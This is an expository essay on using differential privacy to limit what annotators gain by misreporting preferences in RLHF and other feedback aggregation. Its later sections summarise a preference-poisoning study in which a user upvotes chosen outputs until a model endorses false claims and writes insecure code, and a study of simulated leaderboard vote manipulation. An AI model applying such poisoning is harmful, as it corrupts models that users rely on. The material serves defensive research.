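# Differential privacy as approximate strategyproofness in feedback aggregation

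## What do differential privacy and strategyproofness mean when a model learns from human judgements?

A procedure that computes something from many people's data is differentially private when a change in one person's data changes the probability of any result only slightly. Strategyproofness comes from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies rules for collective decisions when participants have private information and may lie about it. A rule is strategyproof when nobody can do better by lying. Roth (2014), in *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions*, credits Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar with noticing in 2007 that differential privacy implies approximate strategyproofness.

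Differential privacy and strategyproofness are both relevant to training language models, because developers train these models partly by asking people, called annotators, which outputs they like. Some annotators may care how the finished model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of annotators who systematically misreport their preferences so that the model will repeat narratives they favour.

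### From comparisons to a policy

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) describes the usual pipeline, with OpenAI's InstructGPT as its example. The developer takes prompts from an existing collection and has a pre-trained language model write two responses to each. An annotator marks the better response. This judgement is a comparison, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) counts among the simplest and most common forms of human feedback.

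Comparisons come without numbers attached, and training needs numbers. So the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives every response a score, and links scores to judgements through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73, that an annotator picks A. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and a difference of 0 gives 0.50. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged.

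Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. Theoretical papers usually assume a linear reward model, in which d numerical features describe each response and the score is their weighted sum, so fitting only has to learn the d weights. Chowdhury and colleagues note that one way to get such features is to remove the last layer of a pre-trained language model.

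The basic version of this method sums one term per comparison across all annotators, without recording who made each comparison. Suppose 100 annotators judge the same pair, and 70 choose A while 30 choose B. If the reward model is free to fit this pair exactly, it scores A higher than B by ln(70/30), about 0.85. If one annotator switches from B to A, the difference rises to ln(71/29), about 0.90. The difference would also be 0.85 if one hesitant person had made all 100 judgements and chosen A 70 times, so the formula treats disagreement between people as if it were noise around a shared opinion.

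The last step trains the policy, the rule the system uses to choose its responses. The policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, name ChatGPT and Claude as systems built this way. They contrast this method with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

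A small change in the scores can cause a large change in the policy. If 51 judgements favour response A and 50 favour response B, the fitted difference in scores is about +0.02, and a policy that always picks the higher-scoring response picks A. Changing one judgement from A to B makes the difference about −0.02, and the policy then always picks B.

### What counts as a gain from lying

Whether an annotator benefits from lying depends on what she wants. Mechanism design measures this with utility, a number that expresses how much a participant values an outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each annotator a private reward function and define her utility from a policy as the average score that function would give the policy's responses. Suppose an annotator values formal responses at 0.9 and chatty ones at 0.4, and the policy answers formally 60% of the time. Her expected utility is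 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If lying raises the share of formal responses to 62%, her utility rises to 0.71.

A misreport is a judgement that an annotator gives, against her real preference, to change the outcome. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, however, even an honest annotator will sometimes choose the response she values less. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore define honesty in terms of the reward function. An honest annotator judges at random with the probabilities that her true reward function implies, while a dishonest one uses the probabilities of some other function. The annotator sees the same prompts and responses whether or not she is honest.

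A strategy is dominant when no other strategy does better, whatever the other participants do. A procedure is strategyproof when honest reporting is a dominant strategy for every participant. This is a demanding property because honest reporting must be optimal however the others behave. It means that an annotator has no reason to predict how others will judge, or to hire someone to predict it.

Suppose five annotators each name their ideal level of formality from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. The mean and the median are both 5. If the developer uses the mean, the annotator whose ideal is 2 can lower the result to 4.6 by answering 0. If the developer uses the median, answering 0 leaves the result at 5, and she could change it only by answering above 5, which would move it further from her ideal. So the median is strategyproof in this setting and the mean is not.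 Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that existing methods of learning from comparisons are not strategyproof either.

The approximate version allows a small gain. A procedure is η-strategyproof when, for every annotator, every set of reports by the others and every possible misreport,

E[utility after honest reporting] ≥ E[utility after misreporting] − η

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all the randomness in the judgements and in the procedure. With utilities between 0 and 1, η = 0.01 means that no lie can earn more than one hundredth of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. The annotator who liked formal responses gained exactly that much, so a 0.01-strategyproof procedure could still leave her this opportunity. Many papers write ε for this number as well, although it is a different quantity from the ε of differential privacy.

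### What differential privacy requires

Two datasets are neighbours when they differ in one person's data. Write D and D′ for two neighbours, and M for a procedure with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Since D and D′ can swap places, the bound limits both increases and decreases in an outcome's probability. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so if an outcome had a 20% chance before one person changed her data, its chance afterwards is between 18.1% and 22.1%. At ε = 1, the range is 7.4% to 54.4%.

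The standard illustration of differential privacy is a survey with one embarrassing yes/no question. Suppose a company asks 1,000 annotators whether they have ever judged a pair of responses without reading both. Each annotator flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. If it lands heads, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says it with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do the probabilities of answering "no", so the procedure is ε-differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1. A single "yes" is only weak evidence about the person who gave it. The company can still learn about the group, because if a fraction p has skipped the reading, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 400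 of the 1,000 say "yes", the company's estimate is p = 0.30. This technique, which statisticians call randomised response, dates from 1965, four decades before differential privacy was named.

A weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small slack:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Survey software might have a fault that, with probability one in a million, prints an annotator's true answer, labelled "true answer". The output "true answer: yes" would then have probability one in a million if she skipped the reading and zero if she did not. Multiplying zero by e^ε still gives zero, but adding δ = 0.000001 covers the difference. δ has to stay far below one divided by the number of participants. With 1,000 annotators and δ = 1/1,000, a procedure could publish the true answer of one annotator chosen at random and still meet the definition.

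A procedure whose output depends on the data must use randomness to be differentially private. If a procedure without randomness gives different outputs on two datasets, we can turn one dataset into the other by changing one person's judgements at a time, and the output must change at some step. At that step, the probability of the new output jumps from 0 to 1, which no value of ε allows. The policy that flipped from A to B on a single judgement is not differentially private for this reason.

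Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 to protect secrets. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) describe it as a promise to participants that taking part in a study will not affect them. They give the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer. The study has harmed him, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his record, and differential privacy concerns only the difference his record makes. NIST, the US standards institute, lists large technology companies and the US Census Bureau among those that have used it successfully.

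The inequality bounds how far one person can move the distribution of results, whether she wants to hide something or influence the outcome. In *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, Pai and Roth (2018) therefore treat it as a tool for making mechanisms stable and apply it to auctions and other settings where nobody has asked for privacy.

Any computation on a differentially private output keeps the guarantee, as long as it does not use the protected data again. A developer who fits the reward model privately can therefore train a policy on its scores without adding more noise. Cho and Sun (2026) take this approach in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, imposing differential privacy on reward learning alone and deriving the policy from the result.

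### Whose influence, over which data, and who adds the noise

"One person's data" is ambiguous when each of n annotators supplies m comparisons. Comparison-level privacy (often called item-level) covers a change in one comparison, while annotator-level privacy (often called user-level) covers a change in everything one annotator contributed. Changing m comparisons one after another compounds the permitted factor e^ε m times, so comparison-level privacy with parameter ε guarantees only mε for the whole annotator. With ε = 0.1 and m = 100, the annotator-level parameter is 10, which permits a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and so hardly limits the annotator's influence.

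Zhang and colleagues object to comparison-level guarantees on privacy grounds, because an annotator typically contributes many judgements. In their example, an investment adviser who rates a model's recommendations may reveal her strategy and her appetite for risk. The objection is at least as strong for strategic behaviour, because someone who wants to steer a model has no reason to lie only once, and the misreports that Kleine Buening and colleagues consider can alter all of an annotator's judgements together. We therefore can't infer much about incentives from a claim that a training method is "differentially private with ε = 1" unless we know whether the guarantee covers one comparison or all of an annotator's judgements.

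Papers also differ in which part of a comparison they protect. Full privacy allows the prompt, the two responses and the judgement to change between neighbouring datasets, while label privacy allows only the judgement to change and treats the rest as public. Chowdhury and colleagues defend label privacy on the ground that prompts usually come from public collections. Label privacy also suits the strategic problem well when the developer assigns the prompts and responses, since an annotator can then lie only through her judgements. It is a poor fit when users write their own prompts or decide which conversations to rate, because they can choose what goes into the dataset as well as how to judge it.

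Models of differential privacy differ in who adds the noise. In the central model, annotators give their true judgements to a collector, who adds noise while computing the result. The tutorial *Local Differential Privacy* (2019) points out that this requires trust, since the collector sees everything. In the local model, each annotator's answer passes through a randomiser before it leaves her, as in the coin-flipping survey, so the collector never learns the original. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) adds a distributed model, which commonly uses cryptography to do part of the trusted collector's work.

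Local noise reduces accuracy. In the survey of 1,000 annotators, the coin flips give the estimated number of "yes" people a standard deviation of about 27. If a trusted collector instead counted the true answers and added a single random number to the total, the standard deviation at the same ε would be about 1.3.

The local model has another weakness when annotators are strategic, because its guarantee assumes that each of them uses the randomiser. To undo the effect of the coins, the company counts every "yes" it receives as 1.5 people and every "no" as −0.5. An annotator whose true answer is "no" adds 0 to the total on average if she follows the instructions. If she lies about her answer but still flips the coins, she adds 1 on average. If she ignores the coins and says "yes", she adds 1.5. She cannot skip the noise when a central collector adds it afterwards.

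In either model, the inequality treats a lie and an honest opinion that few others share the same way. Both are data from one person, so the procedure has to limit their influence equally. If no single annotator can change the result much, lying may not be worth the trouble, but an honest, unusual opinion also has little effect. The University of Washington's slides *Lecture 26 differential privacy* list this under fairness and remark that the method hides the contribution of small groups by design.

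## Can an annotator gain by misreporting, and can that gain be removed entirely?

An annotator can gain by misreporting, as an example with two annotators and two responses shows. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe each response by two numerical features, which are (1/2, 1/2) for response a and (3/4, 0) for response b. The first annotator cares only about the first feature, so her true weights are (1, 0) and she values a at 1/2 and b at 3/4. The second cares only about the second feature, with weights (0, 1), and values a at 1/2 and b at 0.

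Suppose the developer has enough comparisons to learn each annotator's weights exactly, and picks the response with the highest total utility. If both annotators are honest, response a has a total of 1 and response b has 3/4, so the developer picks a. The first annotator would rather have b. She can get it by judging as if she disliked the second feature, with weights (1, −1). Under those weights, her utility appears to be 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 for a and is still 3/4 for b. The totals become 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the developer picks b. The first annotator's true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second annotator's falls from 1/2 to 0.

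This lie needs only a modest change in behaviour. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, when the first annotator compares a with b directly, she chooses b 56% of the time if she is honest and 68% of the time if she uses the false weights.

A developer who picks the response that is best for the worst-off annotator has the same problem. In a second example from the same paper, the second annotator has weights (1/2, 1/2). Response a then gives both annotators 1/2, while b gives them 3/4 and 3/8, so the developer picks a. If the first annotator again reports (1, −1), a appears to give her 0 and the developer switches to b.

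### Exaggerating about something nobody cares about

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single liar can make a welfare-maximising method almost arbitrarily bad. Their construction works for any number of annotators, but suppose there are eleven. Ten care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each. The eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain brand, with a weight of 1, the largest anyone may report. Response a scores 0.9999 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Response b scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for mentioning the brand and 0.99995 for bullet points, which none of them cares about.

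Under honest reporting, a has a total utility of 0.9999 and b has 0.01. If the eleventh annotator claims to care only about bullet points, with the full weight of 1, b appears to have a total of 0.99995 and wins. The winner's true total utility falls from 0.9999 to 0.01. The lie works because no honest annotator has an opinion about bullet points, so no honest report offsets the false one.

The construction relies on the ten honest annotators having weak preferences, since their weights add up to exactly what one person may report. If each had a weight of 1, response a would have a total of about 10 and the lie would fail. The liar's utility rises only from 0 to 0.01, while the other ten lose almost everything. A 0.01-strategyproof procedure could therefore still allow this lie, so limiting what a liar can gain does not necessarily limit the damage she can do.

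### Pooled comparisons work like a Borda count

These examples assume that the developer learns each annotator's preferences separately, but the basic pipeline pools all the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count. In a Borda election, voters rank all the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

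It is easy to manipulate a Borda count. Suppose three annotators compare four responses, with these true rankings:

- First annotator: A, B, C, D
- Second annotator: B, A, C, D
- Third annotator: B, A, D, C

B earns 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 points and A earns 3 + 2 + 2 = 7, so B wins. If the first annotator moves B to the bottom and reports A, C, D, B, then B drops to 6 points and A wins with 7, although two of the three annotators prefer B. Her report is truthful about A and reverses only her judgements of B against C and D.

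Siththaranjan and colleagues take the incentive to misreport from existing results about voting. Whether annotators act on it is a separate question.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable result about pooled comparisons because they assume the finished system chooses between two responses at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, instead of always picking the higher-scoring one. If the system faces the same mix of questions as in training, everyone's average utility is the same as if it drew a random annotator for each question and copied her judgement. An annotator whose judgement may be copied has no reason to give a false one, so pooled training is strategyproof in this model as long as annotators always choose the response they prefer.

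Annotators can again gain by exaggerating if they choose probabilistically, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes. An honest annotator who values response A one point above response B picks A 73% of the time. If she is one of ten annotators and instead picks A every time, the system gives response A about 2.7 percentage points more often. The result also doesn't cover a policy that reinforcement learning has pushed towards the highest score, because such a policy no longer chooses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

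### What it costs to rule out every profitable lie

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any exactly strategyproof method with n annotators achieves at most 1/n of the best possible welfare in the worst case. If the best policy has an average utility of 1, the shortfall is at least (n − 1)/n. With ten annotators, the method achieves at most 10% of the optimum, a shortfall of at least 0.9. More data does not help, because the result holds even if the developer knows the reported preferences perfectly.

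The proof treats annotation as voting. It takes a single prompt with several possible responses and gives each response its own feature, so that an annotator's weights can express any ranking. Each annotator values her favourite at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1, and the rest at almost 0. A training method then takes in rankings and outputs one response, which makes it a voting rule. If no annotator can gain by lying to the training method, no voter can gain by lying under this voting rule.

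The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, severely restricts such rules. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule without randomness is dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. (The median in the formality example escapes the theorem because everyone there preferred levels closer to her own ideal, which excludes many rankings.)

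Dictatorship can greatly reduce total utility. Suppose the dictator ranks response 1 first and response 2 second, while all the others rank response 2 first and response 1 last. Response 1 wins with a total utility of about 1, although response 2 would have given almost n. The developer could avoid a dictator by allowing only two fixed responses to win, since a majority vote between them is strategyproof. But the winner will have little total utility if all the annotators consider both responses nearly worthless.

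Differentially private procedures use randomness, so the theorem applies to them only if it covers randomised methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues say it does, citing a later theorem by Allan Gibbard. In their reading, a strategyproof randomised rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules with two fixed outcomes. Their test case gives each annotator a different favourite and puts the same compromise response second on every list. They choose as the compromise a response from a large pool that the two-outcome rules rarely select. If the pool has 400 responses, at least one must have a probability of no more than 0.5% under those rules. The dictatorships pick favourites that only one annotator values. The compromise would give a total of almost n, but it almost never wins.

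This argument has a gap, although the conclusion seems to survive. Gibbard's theorem also allows lotteries in which the annotator drawn does not always get her favourite. One such method draws an annotator at random and tosses a coin between her top two responses. Lying can't help her, because it can only replace one of her two best responses with a worse one. In the test case, this method picks the compromise half the time and achieves more than half of the best possible welfare. A longer list of responses restores the bound. If each annotator has 99 private favourites, each worth barely more to her than the compromise in hundredth place, the coin-toss method never picks the compromise, and a method that spreads its probability evenly over her top hundred picks it 1% of the time.

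The theorem also assumes that annotators can hold any ranking of the possible outcomes. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a narrower setting, in which the system answers many questions and each person's utility is linear in a fixed set of features. More methods are strategyproof in that setting. One of them takes a separate vote on each question, so an annotator who feels strongly about one question can't gain extra influence over it by misreporting on another.

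Such votes ignore how strongly people feel, which can reduce welfare. For random dictatorship, which belongs to the same family, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the welfare loss has no upper limit in the worst case. The loss is greatest when a few people care intensely and a large majority mildly disagrees. In four datasets of real human choices, one of them with 2,387 annotators judging language-model responses, they found only a limited loss. The bound of 1/n therefore poorly predicts how an exactly strategyproof method would perform on ordinary data, though a developer who wants a guarantee for all possible preferences can't get a better one.

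This is the main reason to accept approximate strategyproofness. Kleine Buening and colleagues accept it in their median-based algorithm. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also describes exact strategyproofness as typically too restrictive, and instead limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

### What one user's votes changed in a trained model

The theorems concern idealised methods and don't establish how far one person's feedback can move a real language model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an attacker who has only an ordinary user's access. She writes prompts and votes responses up or down, but the model writes every response. She prompts the model so that it sometimes produces the content she wants to spread, then upvotes that content.

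In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 200 manipulated examples mixed with 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset. They trained it directly on the votes, without a separate reward model.

On multiple-choice questions, the more effective version of the attack raised the share of answers that endorsed a false claim about an invented animal from 5% to 65%. For fake financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%. The attack also made the model write insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the attack.

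When the model answered in its own words, the false claims mostly disappeared. For the invented animal and the fake news, it kept giving its earlier answers with datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of the examples were manipulated. In a preliminary run with 5,000 manipulated examples out of 10,000, 16% of the answers contained false content. Hillel and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation and report figures of 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. They call these effects comparable to the main results, but the numbers are much smaller.

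The most worrying result is that the model still chose the fake news in 73% of multiple-choice answers when 100 manipulated examples were diluted among 10,000 ordinary ones. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of manipulated examples and much less on their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary votes concern other subjects and so do little to cancel the attacker's. The lie about bullet points worked for a similar reason. Hiring more honest annotators may therefore offer little protection unless they judge the same things as the dishonest one. However, the experiment did not go beyond 10,000 ordinary examples, and commercial developers may have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues could not test.

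The experiment measures the attacker's influence rather than her gain from lying, since it gives her no utility function and does not compare her with an honest user. She also chooses her own prompts, which an annotator with assigned comparisons can't do.

### Do people vote strategically in practice?

A high rank on a public leaderboard is valuable to the company behind a model, which gives it a reason to vote strategically. On LMArena, visitors compare responses from two anonymous models, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry model to their votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated dishonest voting on a stored set of more than 100,000 LMArena comparisons between 55 models. Raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 strategic votes. With up to 10,000, a model could rise by as many as 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models rose by more than ten.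 Votes on pairs that did not include the favoured model also helped it, as in the Borda example.

In these simulations, the number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% of them would be about 100,000. Honest votes dilute dishonest ones much better here than in the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, probably because a leaderboard gives each model a single score that all the votes help determine. A language model has many separate behaviours, and few ordinary votes may concern any one of them.

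Fleisig and colleagues did not try to change the live rankings, for ethical reasons, so their results show only what is feasible. For evidence about real voters, they point to Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections. Benjamin Reilly found that strategic voting took place there and was effective.

None of these papers documents an annotator misreporting to steer a reward model. The annotators who reinforce their favoured narratives in the paper by Kleine Buening and colleagues are hypothetical. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists incentive guarantees and robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems. Paid annotators may also have less reason to manipulate than Kiribati's voters, since many annotators may not know how a developer will use their judgements or care about the result. But the lack of documented cases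 is only weak evidence that misreporting is rare, because a developer who sees only the judgements can't easily tell a lie from an honest minority opinion.

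## Why does differential privacy limit what one participant can gain by lying?

A developer can limit what annotators gain by lying, even without being able to tell lies from honest opinions. If changing one annotator's reports hardly changes the probability of any result, no annotator can gain much by misreporting. McSherry and Talwar made this argument in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* in 2007. McSherry (2007) had presented it in a talk of the same title that January.

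McSherry and Talwar were writing about auctions. Suppose a software company, which can copy its product for free, asks buyers what a copy is worth to them and then sets one price for everyone. Buyers have a reason to understate their figures, because that may bring the price down. But if the company uses a differentially private procedure to choose the price, one buyer's figure barely affects the price, so she gains little by understating.

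### The proof

Take an annotator who values each possible result o at u(o), a number between 0 and 1. Let D be the dataset with her honest judgements and D′ the dataset with her misreport, while everyone else's judgements stay the same. Write H for her expected utility if she is honest and L for her expected utility if she lies. If the procedure M is ε-differentially private and has a finite list of possible results, then

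H = Σ u(o) · Pr[M(D) = o]
≥ Σ u(o) · e^−ε · Pr[M(D′) = o]
= e^−ε · L

The second line holds term by term. Differential privacy makes each probability under D at least e^−ε times the probability under D′, and multiplying by u(o) preserves the inequality because u(o) is never negative. Her gain from lying is therefore

L − H ≤ (1 − e^−ε) · L ≤ 1 − e^−ε ≤ ε

The middle step holds because L is at most 1. So an ε-differentially private procedure is η-strategyproof with η = ε. Roth proves the theorem in this form.

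The proof works for every utility function u, so the developer doesn't have to know what the annotator wants. The annotator may care about the model's politics, a competitor's sales or how other people will use the model, but her utility must depend only on the result. If the developer also pays her for agreeing with other annotators, the payment is a separate incentive, and the theorem covers it only if the payment is part of the private output. The proof also doesn't assume that D contains the truth, so it limits the gain from any change of report, including a change from a lie to the truth.

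The ε in the theorem has to be the annotator-level parameter, because a liar can change all her judgements.

### Why different papers give different bounds

Pai and Roth apply the inequality in the other direction, starting from L ≤ e^ε · H. This limits the gain to (e^ε − 1) · H, and therefore to e^ε − 1. They simplify this bound to 2ε, because e^ε is at most 1 + 2ε when ε is at most 1. Avigad (2008) states the theorem with e^ε − 1 in seminar slides on McSherry and Talwar's paper. Nissim and Xiao's bound in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* is 2(e^ε − 1) because their utilities range from −1 to 1, an interval twice as long.

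All these bounds are correct, but none of them is the best possible. We get a better one by also looking at what the annotator misses. If u(o) lies between 0 and 1, so does 1 − u(o), and the privacy inequality applies to both. Writing G for the gain L − H, this gives

G ≤ (e^ε − 1) · H
G ≤ (e^ε − 1) · (1 − L)

Adding the two lines gives 2G ≤ (e^ε − 1)(1 − G), because H + 1 − L equals 1 − G. Solving for G,

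G ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

No smaller bound can hold for every ε-differentially private procedure. Suppose a developer asks a single annotator to choose between two responses. With probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε), the developer picks the response she rejected, and otherwise the one she chose. This procedure is ε-differentially private. The annotator gets her favourite with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε) if she is honest and e^ε / (1 + e^ε) if she lies, and the difference equals the bound. At ε = ln 3, lying raises her chance from 1/4 to 3/4.

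For (ε, δ)-differential privacy, each of the two lines gains an extra δ on the right, and the same steps lead to

G ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

This exceeds the previous bound by at most δ. If δ is one in a million, it adds at most one millionth of the annotator's utility scale.

| ε | Tight bound | 1 − e^−ε | e^ε − 1 | 2ε (for ε up to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
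| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 19.1 | – |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.9997 | 2,980 | – |

A bound of 1 or more is useless because nobody can gain more than the whole scale. The formula 2ε reaches 1 at ε = 0.5, which makes the theorem seem useless there, even though the true limit is about a quarter of the scale.

Putting everyone's utility on the same scale hides how much each participant has at stake. Suppose a company would pay $1 million to move from the policy it likes least to the one it likes best. At ε = 0.1, the company could gain up to $50,000 from a lie, which may be much more than it costs to place one dishonest annotator. An annotator who would pay $10 for the same move could gain at most 50 cents.

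### A weak guarantee doesn't mean a large gain

At ε = 8, the theorem only rules out a gain of more than 99.9% of the scale. Deployed systems have used values of this size and larger. *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, cites a 2017 report that put ε at 14 for Apple's iOS 10 and at 43 for iOS 11. Those systems collected data about phone use rather than judgements of responses, but a procedure for aggregating judgements would have almost no worst-case guarantee against lying at such values.

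The actual gain may still be far smaller than the bound, because ε describes the worst case over every possible dataset and every possible change. The example of the perverse developer shows how strange a procedure has to be to reach the bound. When ε is large, the bound doesn't rule out a large gain, and a developer would need another argument or a measurement to find out how large the gain is.

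Reusche and Della Penna (2021), in *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy*, measured how much one bidder could gain by lying in an auction whose rules were set by a neural network. The auction had five bidders and three items, each worth 0 or 1 to a bidder. The most profitable lie they found gained the bidder 0.337 when the network was trained without noise, 0.346 with a small amount of noise, 0.151 with a medium amount, and 0.198 with the largest amount. The lowest revenue over all the auctions fell from 1.993 without noise to 1.713 with the medium amount and 1.191 with the largest.

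The medium noise had a standard deviation only one twentieth the size of the largest gradient (the signal used to adjust the network) that the method allowed. The algorithm also added noise only to the gradients concerned with misreporting, not to those that raise revenue. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing here, yet the best lie lost more than half of its value. I would not rely much on the exact figures, because Reusche and Della Penna call the results preliminary, and taking the best of several noisy training runs makes lying look more profitable than it is.

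### The exponential mechanism

A developer who wants a small ε has to build randomness into the choice of result. Allowing small gains does not help a procedure without randomness, because a lie that changes its outcome replaces one response with another. An annotator who values the old response at almost 0 and the new one at almost 1 then gains nearly the whole scale.

Adding noise directly to the result often works badly. If 1,000 buyers each value a program at $10, a price of $10 earns $10,000 and a price of $10.01 earns nothing. McSherry and Talwar therefore introduced the exponential mechanism, which draws the result from a list and favours results of high quality. Let q(D, o) be the quality of result o on dataset D, and let Δ be the most that one person can change the quality of any result. The mechanism picks o with a probability proportional to

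exp( ε · q(D, o) / (2Δ) )

In the auction, quality is revenue, so $10.01 would have a very low probability even though it is close to the best price.

The formula has a 2 in it because one person's data affects each probability in two ways. Changing that data changes each exponent by at most ε/2, so each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights, which we divide by to get probabilities, also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as ε-differential privacy requires.

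Suppose 101 annotators choose between a formal and a chatty response style, and the quality of a style is its number of votes. One annotator can change either count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. If 60 vote for the formal style and 41 for the chatty one, the formal style wins with probability

e^(30ε) / (e^(30ε) + e^(20.5ε)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−9.5ε))

At ε = 0.1, the formal style wins with probability 0.72 when the split is 60 to 41. If one of its supporters switches, the split becomes 59 to 42 and the probability falls to 0.70. One vote has little influence, but the less popular style wins more than a quarter of the time.

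At ε = 1, the formal style wins with probability 0.9999, and one switch lowers this by about one hundredth of a percentage point. With a split of 51 to 50, the same mechanism picks the formal style with probability 0.62, and one supporter switching lowers this to 0.38. An annotator's influence at a fixed ε thus depends heavily on how the others vote, and the guarantee at ε = 1 has to hold for close votes as well as clear ones.

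None of these switches is a profitable lie. An annotator who prefers the formal style only hurts herself by voting for the chatty one. Nissim and Xiao prove the same for a two-candidate election in which the organiser adds a random number to the vote margin. Once that number is fixed, a voter either can't change the result or gets her favourite by voting for it. Honest voting is therefore optimal whatever the random number is, and this result doesn't depend on privacy.

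With more than two responses, an annotator can gain by lying. In the earlier Borda election with three annotators and four responses, the first annotator made A win instead of B by moving B to the bottom of her ranking. *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses Borda scores as the quality in an exponential mechanism. With four responses, one annotator can change a score by up to 3 points, so the exponent is ε times the score divided by 6.

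At ε = 1, A wins with probability 33.5% if the first annotator is honest and 35.8% if she lies. If she values A at 1 and the other three responses at 0, lying raises her expected value by 0.023, compared with 1 in the ordinary Borda count. If she instead values B at 0.5, lying hurts her because it moves some of B's probability to the responses she values at 0. With so few annotators, this protection also makes the result much less accurate, and B, the rightful winner, wins only 40% of the time.

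More annotators make the mechanism more accurate. With probability 1 − β, the quality of its choice is within (2Δ/ε) · ln(N/β) of the best available, where N is the number of possible results. For two styles and β = 0.05, this margin is 7.4 votes at ε = 1 and 74 votes at ε = 0.1. A 74-vote margin is almost useless with 101 annotators but very good with a million. The margin grows only logarithmically with N, so with 1,000 styles instead of two, it rises from 7.4 votes to about 20 at ε = 1.

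In the auction, accepting a small incentive to lie greatly reduces the loss of revenue. According to Pai and Roth, the exponential mechanism loses revenue on the order of (ln n)/ε with n buyers, while an exactly strategyproof auction they cite loses on the order of √n. For a million buyers and ε = 0.1, these expressions are about 138 and 1,000, ignoring the constants that both results omit.

### Coalitions and people with several accounts

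Exact strategyproofness protects against one liar at a time. Suppose a developer asks three annotators to vote on whether the model should use emojis, and then on whether it should use tables. Each annotator's utility is 0.5 if the model uses neither. The first annotator gains 0.3 from emojis and loses 0.1 from tables. The second gains 0.3 from tables and loses 0.1 from emojis. The third dislikes both.

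If everyone votes honestly, both proposals fail by two votes to one. No annotator can gain by lying on her own, because a false vote on either question can only help the side she opposes. But the first two annotators can agree to support each other's proposal. Both proposals then pass, which raises those two annotators' utilities from 0.5 to 0.7 and lowers the third annotator's.

Differential privacy extends to such deals without any change to the procedure. The permitted factor compounds across k annotators as it does across one annotator's comparisons, so together they can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(kε). The proof then goes through with kε in place of ε, and no member of the coalition can gain more than

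(e^(kε) − 1) / (e^(kε) + 1)

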